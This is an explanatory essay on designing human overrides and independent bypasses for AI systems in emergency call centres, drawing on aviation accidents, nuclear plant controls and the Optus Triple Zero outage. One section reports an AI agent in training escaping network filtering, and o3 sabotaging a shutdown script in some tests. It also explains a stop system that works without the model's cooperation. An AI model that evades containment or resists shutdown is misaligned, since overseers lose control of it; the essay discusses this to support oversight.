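Seoul has tried using AI to answer calls to its emergency number, 119. When there are more calls than staff can answer, an AI "callbot" can talk to up to 240 callers at once, ask what has happened and where, and pass urgent cases to staff first. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the callbot took 11,434 calls in its first four months and classified 2,250 as urgent. Without it, those 2,250 callers could have been on hold among the other 9,184, with staff unable to tell who needed help first. The city's figures do not include how many of the 9,184 also turned out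 to be urgent, so they are not enough to judge the callbot's safety.

The callbot also treats several similar reports from one area as a possible sign of a larger disaster. New Orleans uses the same pattern to screen callers out. A centre could do both if it still counted the repeat calls it screened out and alerted a supervisor when there were far more than a crash normally causes.

Critics worry that AI's narrow role will expand. A fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, warned in Northeastern Global News that agencies could drift towards having AI handle 911 calls entirely. The Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025) announced its callbot for surges in calls, but already planned to use it for some emergency calls at normal times, at first with people monitoring the AI's responses live. Fairfax County tested its system on simple questions and announced a possible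 second phase that would include reports of old thefts. Each extension looks small, and the previous stage's good record supports it, but that record comes from easier calls.

The AI's role can also grow without anyone deciding to extend it. If AI saves two hours a day, a city under budget pressure can more easily leave a post empty. With fewer call-takers, all of them are busy at the same time more often, so the AI takes more calls and appears to save even more time. If the AI then stops working, fewer people are there to answer. Callers can't easily object because New Orleans does not explicitly tell them they are talking to AI, although GovTech describes the voice as obviously not human. Fasold knew of no city policy on the subject.

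New Orleans is partly a counterexample. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First* (2023) presented the tool as one for any incident that caused a spike in calls, and the agency has since used it only for crashes. But its assurances about future use differ. Fasold told GovTech that AI would never take real emergency calls, while in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* Fasold rules out other kinds of 911 call only "until and unless we can ensure its functionality".

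Callers stuck on hold are a good reason to use a narrow tool, provided the centre limits how far its use can grow. The centre could cap the share of 911 calls the software takes each month, publish the actual share, and require whoever approved the tool to decide again if the share exceeds the cap. Carbyne's figures imply about 39 screened calls a day in New Orleans, out of more than 1,000, so a 5% cap would leave some room for a bad month. The document that sets the cap should also fix the distance, the time limit and the accepted answer, and name the person who may change them.

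## Making override work in the time available

A call-taker who spots an AI's mistake can correct it only if there is still time. An override that takes ten seconds to use is useless if the caller hangs up after eight. Designers therefore need to find out how long people have to act before choosing buttons, displays or rules about who may use each control.

### The time budget

A person who overrules a machine has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the machine is doing, decide what to do about it and act. The equipment then takes a moment to respond. The override works only if:

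noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + equipment delay < time until harm

The clock starts when the machine makes its mistake, which may be well before any alarm.

Suppose a call-taker watches live transcripts while software handles routine calls. The software misclassifies a report of a gas leak as a question about a gas bill and will end the call in 12 seconds. The call-taker looks at the transcript after 6 seconds, needs 5 to read it, 3 to decide and 2 to press a button, and the phone system takes 1 to transfer the call. The transfer would therefore happen after 17 seconds, 5 seconds after the call ended. A better button might save one second, and an alert that halved the time to notice the call would save three, but neither is enough. Keeping the line open for 10 seconds after the software would otherwise hang up would give the call-taker 22 seconds, which is enough.

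People's response times also vary. If the call-taker usually needs 17 seconds but takes more than 25 one time in ten, a limit of 22 seconds is too short for at least a tenth of these callers. A centre should therefore plan for the slow responses.

Pilots have a similar amount of time to respond to cockpit warnings. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) gives figures for two cockpit systems. The ground warning system issues a caution about 40 to 60 seconds before the aircraft might hit terrain and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before. The system for avoiding collisions with other aircraft issues instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. A collision warning in a car may leave the driver only a few seconds.

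The caution lets pilots work out what is wrong before they have to act. A call centre could copy this by alerting a call-taker when the software prepares to end a doubtful call, and again just before it disconnects.

Noticing that an override is needed is often the hardest step, because people have little reason to keep watching a machine that is nearly always right. In a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026), Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, called people "poor monitors" and cited a 1951 National Research Council report that had already said so. She wants automation to detect when it is reaching its limits and signal that it needs help.

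But people come to depend on such requests. In an experiment Inagaki describes, 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, an alert prompted them to brake themselves. When the alert failed to appear after seven trials with correct alerts, the students braked significantly later. The time budget therefore has to work without the alert too, or the centre has to accept that people will often miss the override when the alert fails.

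### Automation surprise

An automation surprise is a machine action that its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings analysed such surprises in a 1997 handbook chapter, drawing largely on airline cockpits. Older machines mostly acted on a person's direct command, but newer ones can also act on a setting someone entered an hour ago, a sensor reading or a designer's rule. If the machine gives little sign of what it is about to do, the operator learns what it did only from the effects.

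Surprised operators typically ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Until they know, they can't tell whether to stop it, since an unexpected action may be the right one. A surprise can use up all the available time before anyone reaches for the override.

An Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. French investigators thought the crash most likely began when the crew tried to set an angle of 3.3 degrees with the system in the other mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate.

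Inagaki traces surprises to designers' wrong assumptions about how people will use a system, operators' misunderstanding of what it is meant to do, and differences in the information people and machines have about the situation. Better design can't always prevent these surprises. For example, when a low-speed cruise control can no longer detect the car ahead, it can stay active or switch to standby, and either may surprise the driver.

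Inagaki and colleagues added a level 6.5 to the ten levels of automation, at which the machine acts without asking for approval but first announces what it will do. In a call centre, the screen might show "Sending caller to nurse line in 5 seconds: caller reported a cold". The call-taker may not have time to prevent the transfer, but will know why the caller has disappeared from the list and can get them back.

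### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people within five months, although the pilots had switches that could disable the system pushing the nose down. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on older 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS to lower it by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

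Indonesia's transport safety committee described the first accident in its 2019 final report. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight left Jakarta with a recently fitted sensor that read 21 degrees too high.

1. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a warning of a stall. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down, for up to ten seconds at a time.
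3. The captain pressed a thumb switch to move the tail back, which interrupted MCAS.
4. Five seconds after the captain released the switch, MCAS started again.
5. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

The override was a pair of switches between the pilots that cut power to the tail's electric motor. Pilots learned to use them when the motor kept running without a command, which is called a runaway. But MCAS paused whenever the captain used the thumb switch, so it didn't look like a runaway. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movement on older 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS. The crew's manuals didn't describe MCAS.

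Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cutout switches and reached their destination. They did not mention the switches in their maintenance report, so the next crew had no way of knowing what had worked. A call centre can make the same mistake at a change of shift. If a call-taker overrules the AI, the next shift should see on its screens what the call-taker did and why.

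Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, so pilots would have to correct about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

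The US National Transportation Safety Board found another gap in the assessment. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the unwanted tail movement, but without the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a failed sensor would also produce. Boeing therefore measured response times for an easier problem than a real sensor failure. A centre that times its call-takers in a quiet training room, with one error and no queue, would make the same mistake.

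After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so after MCAS had moved the tail twice. But the switches also cut power to the thumb switches that the pilots used to control the tail. The pilots had to turn a wheel by hand, and at high speed the force of the air made it too hard to move. Nearly three minutes later the power was back on, apparently because the crew wanted to use the thumb switches. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

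American investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power and so made the trim wheel harder to turn. The criticism is fair, but a crew needs much more than four seconds to use an override if they must identify an unfamiliar fault, ignore several false warnings and control their speed at the same time.

When the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, it required MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagreed. The new version also acts only once each time that angle becomes too high, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

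All three changes are useful in a call centre. Software should not cancel an ambulance because of one misheard word. Once a dispatcher has reversed one of its actions, the software should not repeat that action unless it receives new information. Staff must still have the tools they need to repair the damage after switching it off. For instance, if the AI enters addresses, switching it off must not lock the address field.

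### Conflicting orders at Überlingen

A quick override can still do harm if the people involved follow different orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that warned controllers of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to Zurich.

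The German accident investigators' 2004 report gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The on-board systems told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, and the 757 descended |
| 29 | The controller repeated the order to the Tupolev, and its crew acknowledged it |
| 22 | The 757's system told its crew to descend faster |
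| 8 | The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board |

Either order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller's order would have sent the Tupolev down while the 757 stayed level, and the on-board systems' orders would have sent the Tupolev up and the 757 down. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed their on-board system, so both aircraft descended.

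The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was sending them down. The controller had no display of the systems' instructions. The investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory.

In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller's order to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The violent manoeuvre that followed injured about 100 people.

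Since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow the collision avoidance system even if a controller says the opposite, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports doing so, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The system takes precedence because the units on the two aircraft coordinate to give opposite directions, while a controller may be working from older information and can't see which direction each pilot has been given.

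The same problem exists in dispatch. Suppose two ambulances are free and two patients need them. The software sends the first crew to patient A and the second to patient B, while the dispatcher gives the opposite orders by radio. Either plan would get an ambulance to both patients. But if the first crew follows the software and the second follows the dispatcher, both go to patient A and nobody goes to patient B. The crews need to know beforehand which one to follow, and the other has to stop giving orders.

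At Überlingen the machine had the better information, but that won't always be true in dispatch. A dispatcher may have just heard from the caller that a road is closed. The radio order should then take precedence, and the dispatch software should change both assignments on its screens as soon as the dispatcher enters one.

### When the machine should overrule the pilot

Sometimes a person can no longer act in time and only a machine can. A fighter pilot can faint in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, or stay conscious but lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has attributed 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

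The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. In the early design that Inagaki describes, the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot responds hard enough. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

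Its developers at NASA, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin worked to three priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions was the system's whole purpose, but it came last because fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, losing its protection.

The designers met the second priority mainly by making the system wait until the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. A pilot who knew about the danger would already have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interferes with someone who is in control. If it does, the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by holding a paddle switch on the control stick. A single switch works well because only a conscious pilot can press it.

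By the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student fainted in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Individually, these cases are strong evidence, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. But a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act.

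MCAS and Auto-GCAS both took control of an aircraft's pitch from its pilot. MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and pulling back on the column didn't stop it. Auto-GCAS makes one short, recognisable manoeuvre, and the pilot can stop it with a switch under their hand. The comparison suggests that people can tolerate a machine that overrides them if it does so rarely and briefly, and they can cancel it.

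Waiting until the last moment works less well for medical calls. A pilot loses nothing if the system holds off until two seconds before it is too late, but a patient in cardiac arrest gets worse throughout the wait.

A centre can use the fighter's method when waiting does no harm until a fixed point. Suppose a crew must acknowledge a job within 60 seconds or the dispatcher sends another crew, which a busy dispatcher may forget to do. Software could wait 60 seconds, give the dispatcher 10 more to act, and then alert the next crew itself. The dispatcher could cancel this with one key. The software would usually do nothing, because the crew or the dispatcher would already have responded.

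### Limits that people can and cannot push through

Designers can also build in limits that stop dangerous actions before anyone has to override them. A hard limit blocks an action even if the operator insists, while a soft limit resists but then gives way.

In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus A320 prevent a pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling harder than 2.5 g, the load the designers allow for. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still bank more steeply.

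The argument for hard limits is that they save time. A pilot who has to avoid a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once, without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. With soft limits, the pilot has to judge how far to pull, which takes attention and perhaps a second or two.

The argument for soft limits is that the designer may not have foreseen the emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell out of control near California and recovered with forces of about 5 g, twice what its designers allowed for. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. A hard limit at 2.5 g might have left too little room to pull out. But a modern system might also have prevented the fall, so the case doesn't settle the dispute.

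Hard limits are most harmful when the computer has bad data. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight computers false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and they pitched the nose down sharply to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. Dispatch software could fail in the same way if it blocks a dispatcher from sending a free ambulance because an outdated record still shows it as assigned to another job.

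A reasonable rule for call centres is to put hard limits on the AI and soft limits on people. The AI should be unable to disconnect a 911 caller or cancel an ambulance, whatever it concludes from the conversation, so its account in the phone and dispatch systems should lack those commands. An instruction in its prompt is only a soft limit, since the model may misread it.

Dispatchers sometimes have good reasons to do things that look wrong, such as sending an ambulance outside its area or two crews to one address. The software can show a warning that they override by pressing the same key again, and they can explain their reasons later.

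A few hard limits on staff still make sense, for actions that an honest person could never need urgently. For example, nobody needs to delete a call recording in an emergency, so the system can block deletion.

### Who may overrule the AI in a call centre

At least four parties might want to overrule a call centre's AI, and they know different things. Callers know best what is happening to them. Call-takers can compare what the caller says with what the AI has written. Supervisors see patterns across many calls, and the vendor may know about a fault before anyone else. Each needs a single action that overrules the AI without a menu, a password or an explanation.

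| Who | Single action | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Press 0 | Moves the call to the queue for a person, keeping its place |
| Call-taker | Press a "take call" key | Silences the AI and connects the call-taker at once |
| Supervisor | Turn one switch in the control room | Stops the AI from taking new calls and releases the ones it has |
| Vendor | Send one stop command | Stops its own software and alerts the supervisor |

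The phone system should detect the caller's key press itself, so that the override works even if the AI has frozen. Callers should also be able to reach a person by asking for one or staying silent, because someone with injured hands can't press a key and someone hiding can't speak. The centre shouldn't rely on these two methods alone, because they depend on the AI recognising the request or the silence.

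Call-takers need to be able to take over a call from the AI without asking a supervisor first. A 20-second wait for a supervisor's reply would by itself exceed the 12 seconds in the gas leak example. Even if staff take over more often than the centre would like, each takeover usually uses only a few minutes of a call-taker's day, and frequent takeovers may show that the AI isn't working well.

The supervisor's switch needs more care because it affects many callers. If the AI is talking to 30 people and the supervisor turns it off, all 30 join the queue at once. The queue should place anyone who has mentioned an injury, fire or violence near the front, and each call should include the AI's notes, marked as unchecked. A supervisor who knows that callers will be handled this way is more likely to use the switch when it is needed.

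The vendor should be able to stop the AI but not restart it. After a repair, the vendor may be confident the software works, but it can't know whether the centre is ready to hand calls back. The centre should also decide whether to change the conditions under which the AI takes calls, such as the 200-metre radius in New Orleans.

Whoever takes over from the AI has to know what it has already done. Inagaki wants displays that let people recognise what the automation intends, understand its reasons, share its picture of the situation and see its limits. A full transcript contains much of this, but at an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a 200-word exchange takes 50 seconds to read. A call-taker who has just pressed a key needs something shorter:

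- **Caller reported:** chest pain, man aged about 60
- **AI told the caller:** an ambulance is on its way
- **AI did:** entered the address as 15 Mill Road, but no ambulance sent yet
- **Not clear:** whether the patient is awake

The third line is the most urgent because it contradicts the second. The caller believes help is coming and may not ask again. MCAS left the tail out of position after the pilots had stopped it, and an AI can similarly leave behind a false promise, a wrong address or a cancelled job. The display should keep showing these problems until someone deals with them.

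### Which order wins

Since several people can overrule the AI, they can also contradict one another. A centre could use these rules, in order:

1. If one order sends help and another withholds it, help goes until a person has spoken to the caller.
2. A caller who asks for a person gets one, whatever the AI has concluded.
3. On what is happening to the caller, the person talking to the caller overrules everyone else.
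4. On which crew goes where, the dispatcher overrules the AI, and the supervisor overrules the dispatcher.
5. Crews follow the latest order from the dispatcher's desk by radio if it differs from the screen in the vehicle.
6. Whoever loses stops giving orders on that point until the winner releases it.

Under rule 1, if the AI marks a call as a duplicate but a call-taker thinks it is a second crash, an ambulance goes. The rule doesn't determine which crew to send. If only one ambulance is left for two patients, rule 1 doesn't determine who gets it, because either order sends help. The supervisor then chooses under rule 4.

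Rule 3 could fail if a call-taker misunderstands the caller and the AI is right. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. But under rule 1 the AI's alert would still send the ambulance, and the call-taker could withdraw it only after checking the patient's breathing. The order matters because if rule 3 came first, the call-taker could dismiss the alert without asking anything.

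The sixth rule, which the Überlingen controller did not have, also applies to software. When a dispatcher redirects a crew by radio, the dispatch system should stop sending that crew its original route. Ideally, the dispatcher's entry cancels the old order automatically, since a dispatcher dealing with two callers may forget to do it.

Staff can't work through six rules during a call. They should learn the outcomes for common conflicts, and the software should apply the rules wherever it can. For example, if the call-taker's key always silences the AI, nobody has to remember who has priority.

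### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, using other software as tools. In a call centre, it might ring callers back, update records and request vehicles. Stopping an agent is harder than silencing an AI voice on the phone, because the agent may have several tasks under way and may have started programs that keep running after it stops.

Stopping an AI system can take much longer than noticing the problem. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, in which an agent in training used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and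 staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The alert took only about 12 minutes of the roughly 2 hours 40 minutes between the first successful query and the shutdown, so a faster alert would have helped very little.

In November OpenAI described a central stop system for its research computers. *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests more output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the system stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

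If someone had given such an order when the September alert was acknowledged, the agent would have stopped about 16 minutes after its first query. But the 35 seconds cover only the last step in the time budget, not the 12 minutes before the alert or any time staff spend deciding.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access. This gives staff more time to respond to an agent that escapes one control, because the agent has less opportunity to do harm.

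Control Room can stop the model without its cooperation, because the software that runs the model enforces the stop. This is the right arrangement even if the model usually obeys. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. That model is old, and later ones may behave better, but a stop command that works 93% of the time would be unacceptable in an emergency service. A model can also fail to obey because it has crashed or misread the command.

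Microsoft has approached the problem through the model's own behaviour. Microsoft AI has drafted a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company wants to use for models from 2027 onwards (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

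Such training is useful because a cooperative agent can stop cleanly, for instance by finishing a sentence to a caller or reporting which jobs are incomplete. A centre can therefore ask the agent to stop, then cut it off a second or two later whether or not it has replied.

凤凰网 reports that if Control Room breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, it refuses all requests until service returns, so an attacker or a faulty model can't escape control by disabling it. A research laboratory would lose some work during such a failure. In a call centre, the same design would leave callers with a silent line, so a failure of the stop system must also send them to people. The AI can then run only while the stop system is working. If the stop system were available 99.9% of the time, the AI would be out of action for nearly nine extra hours a year, and the centre would need enough staff to cover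 them.

Thirty-five seconds would also be too slow for live calls. If an AI is talking to 60 callers and each conversation lasts 90 seconds on average, about 23 conversations will end in those 35 seconds, and some of those callers may hang up with wrong advice. The centre's own phone system should separate the callers from the AI within a second or so, while the vendor's slower command shuts down the model.

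When the centre stops an agent that can also request vehicles or change records, it should cancel the agent's logins at the same moment. Otherwise a program the agent started earlier could keep sending requests. Someone then has to go through the work the agent left unfinished, starting with any caller who is expecting an ambulance or a call back.

American politicians disagree about who should have the power to shut down the most advanced models. Stan reports that one bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown, while another would leave that power with the companies. Experts doubt that either approach would be simple, because large models run in many data centres and a company may not control all of them. A call centre's task is easier because it only has to disconnect the model from its own phones and dispatch software, which a supervisor can do even when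 the vendor can't be reached.

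## Building a bypass that does not pass through the AI

Disconnecting a faulty AI helps callers only if another route, a bypass, takes them to a person. The bypass has to be independent of the AI and different from it in design so that it still works after the AI has failed. It also has to be triggered by the failure that actually occurs and work fast enough that people wait for it; otherwise callers won't get through.

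### Four properties of a bypass

A bypass can have its own power supply and network and still depend on the AI to release the call. In some designs, the phone system hands the whole call to the vendor's software, which has to send it back when the caller needs a person. If that software freezes, the caller stays connected to it and can't reach a person. A safer design keeps the caller's line in the phone system and adds the AI as a second party, as in a conference call. The phone system can then drop the AI and connect a call-taker without any action by the AI.

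A bypass designed differently from the AI protects against faults that a copy of the AI would share. A second copy of a speech recogniser mishears the same accents as the first, and a rival company's product may too if both companies trained on similar recordings. A recorded message that asks callers to press a key uses no speech recognition, so it still works for callers whom neither product understands.

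The bypass's trigger must detect the failure it is meant to cover. A bypass that starts only when the AI's server stops replying will not start if the AI still handles routine requests well but can no longer transfer anyone to a call-taker.

Speed matters because callers hang up. If a tenth of the callers still waiting hang up every ten seconds, about 95% will be on the line after 5 seconds and 59% after 50 seconds.

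A weakness in any one property limits the whole bypass. If the bypass works 99% of the time, its trigger detects 80% of the AI's failures and 60% of callers are still waiting when it starts, it helps:

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

Making the bypass ten times more reliable would raise this figure by less than half a percentage point, but starting the bypass while 90% of callers are still waiting would raise the figure to 71%.

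### The Optus outage

During an outage in Australia in September 2025, most affected emergency callers never got through, although two other phone networks were working normally throughout. No AI was involved, but an AI link could make emergency calls fail in the same way.

Australians dial 000, known as Triple Zero. If the caller's own network can't carry the call, the phone should connect through any other network in range, which engineers call camping on. The Optus board commissioned Kerry Schott, a former public official, to review what went wrong. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* reconstructs the events from the review:

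1. Optus asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade a firewall in South Australia. In six earlier upgrades of this kind, nobody had taken the equipment out of service, but this time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it to be on the safe side.
2. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include diverting traffic first. Three reviewers missed the omission.
3. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, staff locked the gateway, the equipment that connects voice calls, without diverting its traffic.
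4. Ordinary calls failed briefly. The phones then registered with a second gateway, stayed connected to it and worked normally.
5. Emergency calls did not follow them, because a phone has to register again for each emergency call. With the usual gateway locked, each phone had to find another way by itself.

The gateway stayed locked for about 14 hours. The review counted 605 affected callers, according to the Australian technology site EFTM (2025). Of these, 150 got through, 84 by another path inside Optus and 66 on a rival network. The other 455, about three in four, did not connect. Optus has linked the outage to two deaths, which coroners are still investigating, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

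The communications regulator took Optus to court in July 2026. ACMA (2026) alleges breaches on 1,005 occasions, with a maximum penalty of A$250,000 for each contravention. The number is higher than 605, probably because many people tried more than once.

The rival networks were available and independent of Optus's gateway, but the switch to them failed. Optus's towers were still working and ordinary calls went through, so there was no clear loss of service to make phones switch networks.

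Optus had already had trouble with this switch in November 2023, when its whole network went down. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* reports that at least 2,697 emergency calls failed. A review for the Australian Government found that Optus had not powered down its 3G towers. Some phones therefore stayed connected to towers that could no longer carry their calls.

### Silence and the ten-second timer

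Laboratory tests for the Schott review showed that phones recover much better from a quick rejection than from no reply. When the network rejected an emergency call within 10 seconds, Apple phones tried a second address and got through. When they received no reply for 10 to 12 seconds, they looked for a 3G network, although Australia's operators had shut theirs down in 2024. Some then moved to another operator, and others kept searching. The ones that connected took 40 to 60 seconds. Samsung phones tried both the second address and 3G whether or not the network had rejected the call.

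Callers heard only silence during the search. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that the review thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long. EFTM points out that a caller who hangs up and redials restarts the search.

A timer on Optus's network that limited how long an emergency call kept trying to connect may have made this worse. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6A phones running Android 12 could not reach Triple Zero again after a failed call, and a shorter timer let them retry sooner. Google fixed the fault in Android 13, but Optus left the timer at 10 seconds, while other Australian networks used 150 to 600. Optus has since returned it to 600 seconds.

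The review found that the timer was the only significant difference between how Optus and the other networks treat emergency calls. The timer may well be why calls failed, but the other networks did not lose a gateway that day, so nobody knows how many of their callers would have got through. The timer change was a reasonable response to a real fault, but its effect depended on other timers inside millions of phones, which Optus did not control.

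The government and the phone companies have since told callers to hang up if nothing happens within about five seconds, try again at once, and then wait in silence for up to a minute, according to iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers 000 camp-on delays can last up to…*. This is sensible advice for existing phones, but it relies on frightened people remembering it. A call centre can do better because it controls its own phone system, which can play "Please hold, connecting you to a person" as soon as the AI fails. That gives callers a reason to stay on the line.

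### Thirteen hours of missed warnings

Optus's staff could have restored service within minutes at any time that night if they had known emergency calls were failing. The first alert came minutes after the work began, and Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the upgrade. Optus asked about another alert half an hour later, but nobody investigated. Monitoring of emergency calls used national totals, which hid a failure in a few states.

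Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls before passing them to the emergency services, did not spot the outage from its call totals either. It told the Senate that 66 extra calls from other networks' customers over 14 hours were not noticeable (iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*). At the average rate for 2025, Telstra's operators would answer about 18,700 calls in 14 hours, so the extra calls were about 0.35% of the total and the 455 lost callers were equivalent to about 2.4%.

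Five customers rang Optus from 10:13 am onwards, before its engineers had noticed the outage, to say they could not reach Triple Zero. The staff who answered followed a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on. South Australia's ambulance service told Optus about the problem at 1:31 pm. Optus then made test calls, declared a major incident at 1:51 and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20. If Optus had acted as quickly on the first customer's report, it would have ended the outage more than three hours earlier.

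Schott blamed carelessness and poor discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, objects that the engineer carried out the approved procedure correctly, and that the review never explains why people chose and approved it. More careful staff might have caught this mistake, but the equipment allowed them to close one route without opening another. Software that blocked engineers from locking a gateway until its traffic had another route would have protected callers however careful the engineer was.

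### The same failure in an AI link

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 calls a day on a non-emergency line and has to transfer ten of them urgently. One night an update breaks the transfer function. The AI still picks up and answers questions about towed cars, so 99% of its calls look normal, and its server passes every health check. The ten callers with an emergency hear "I'm connecting you now" but are never connected.

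As at Optus, routine traffic recovers or never fails, and the call totals barely change. The callers affected are those who need a function that ordinary callers rarely use. If they ring the centre's office to complain, staff may assume they misunderstood the menu.

When the AI's software can't complete a step, it should immediately refuse the call with a standard phone-system error code, so that the phone system can move on instead of waiting for a response. The phone system should also monitor each transfer the AI requests, and make the transfer itself if the caller hasn't reached a person or queue within three seconds of the request.

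A call centre has an easier task than Optus in one respect, because a single phone system handles every call to a non-emergency line and can treat them all alike. In Australia, each phone had to find and connect to another network itself, and each model did this differently.

### Manual controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long required a bypass around safety software, which monitors conditions such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down automatically. In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a policy for plants with digital safety systems. It requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions. These must be independent of the safety computers and different enough from them that a single software fault should not disable both.

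Under the commission's review guidance, the manual controls should also connect to the plant's equipment downstream of the computers' outputs, so a button that only sends a request to the computer would not qualify. The controls must work at system level, so that one action starts a whole safety function and the operator doesn't have to open valves one by one. In 2023 the commission began allowing applicants to propose another arrangement if the plant is comparably safe.

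A 1983 accident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows the value of a bypass that uses a different mechanism from the automatic system. On 25 February, an automatic signal to shut down one of the plant's reactors failed to open the two circuit breakers that should have released the control rods. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. The automatic signal relied on one mechanism in each breaker, which had stuck. The manual control also powered a second, different mechanism in the same breakers, which worked.

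The automatic shutdown had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody noticed because operators happened to use the manual control at almost the same moment. A bypass can hide a fault in this way. If call-takers routinely take over calls that the AI has failed to transfer, callers are safe, but the centre may not learn that the transfer function is broken unless the phone system records who made each transfer.

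Salem's manual control was only partly independent because the manual and automatic routes ended at the same breakers. For some functions, a 1984 US rule goes further and requires equipment that is separate from the shutdown system all the way from the sensor's output to the final device.

Nuclear plants often have more time to respond than call centres. The commission's reviewers look more closely at a manual action when operators would have less than about 30 minutes to spare. A call centre can copy the separate wiring, but it can't rely on someone walking over to a panel, because a caller may give up in 30 seconds.

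### Emergency stops

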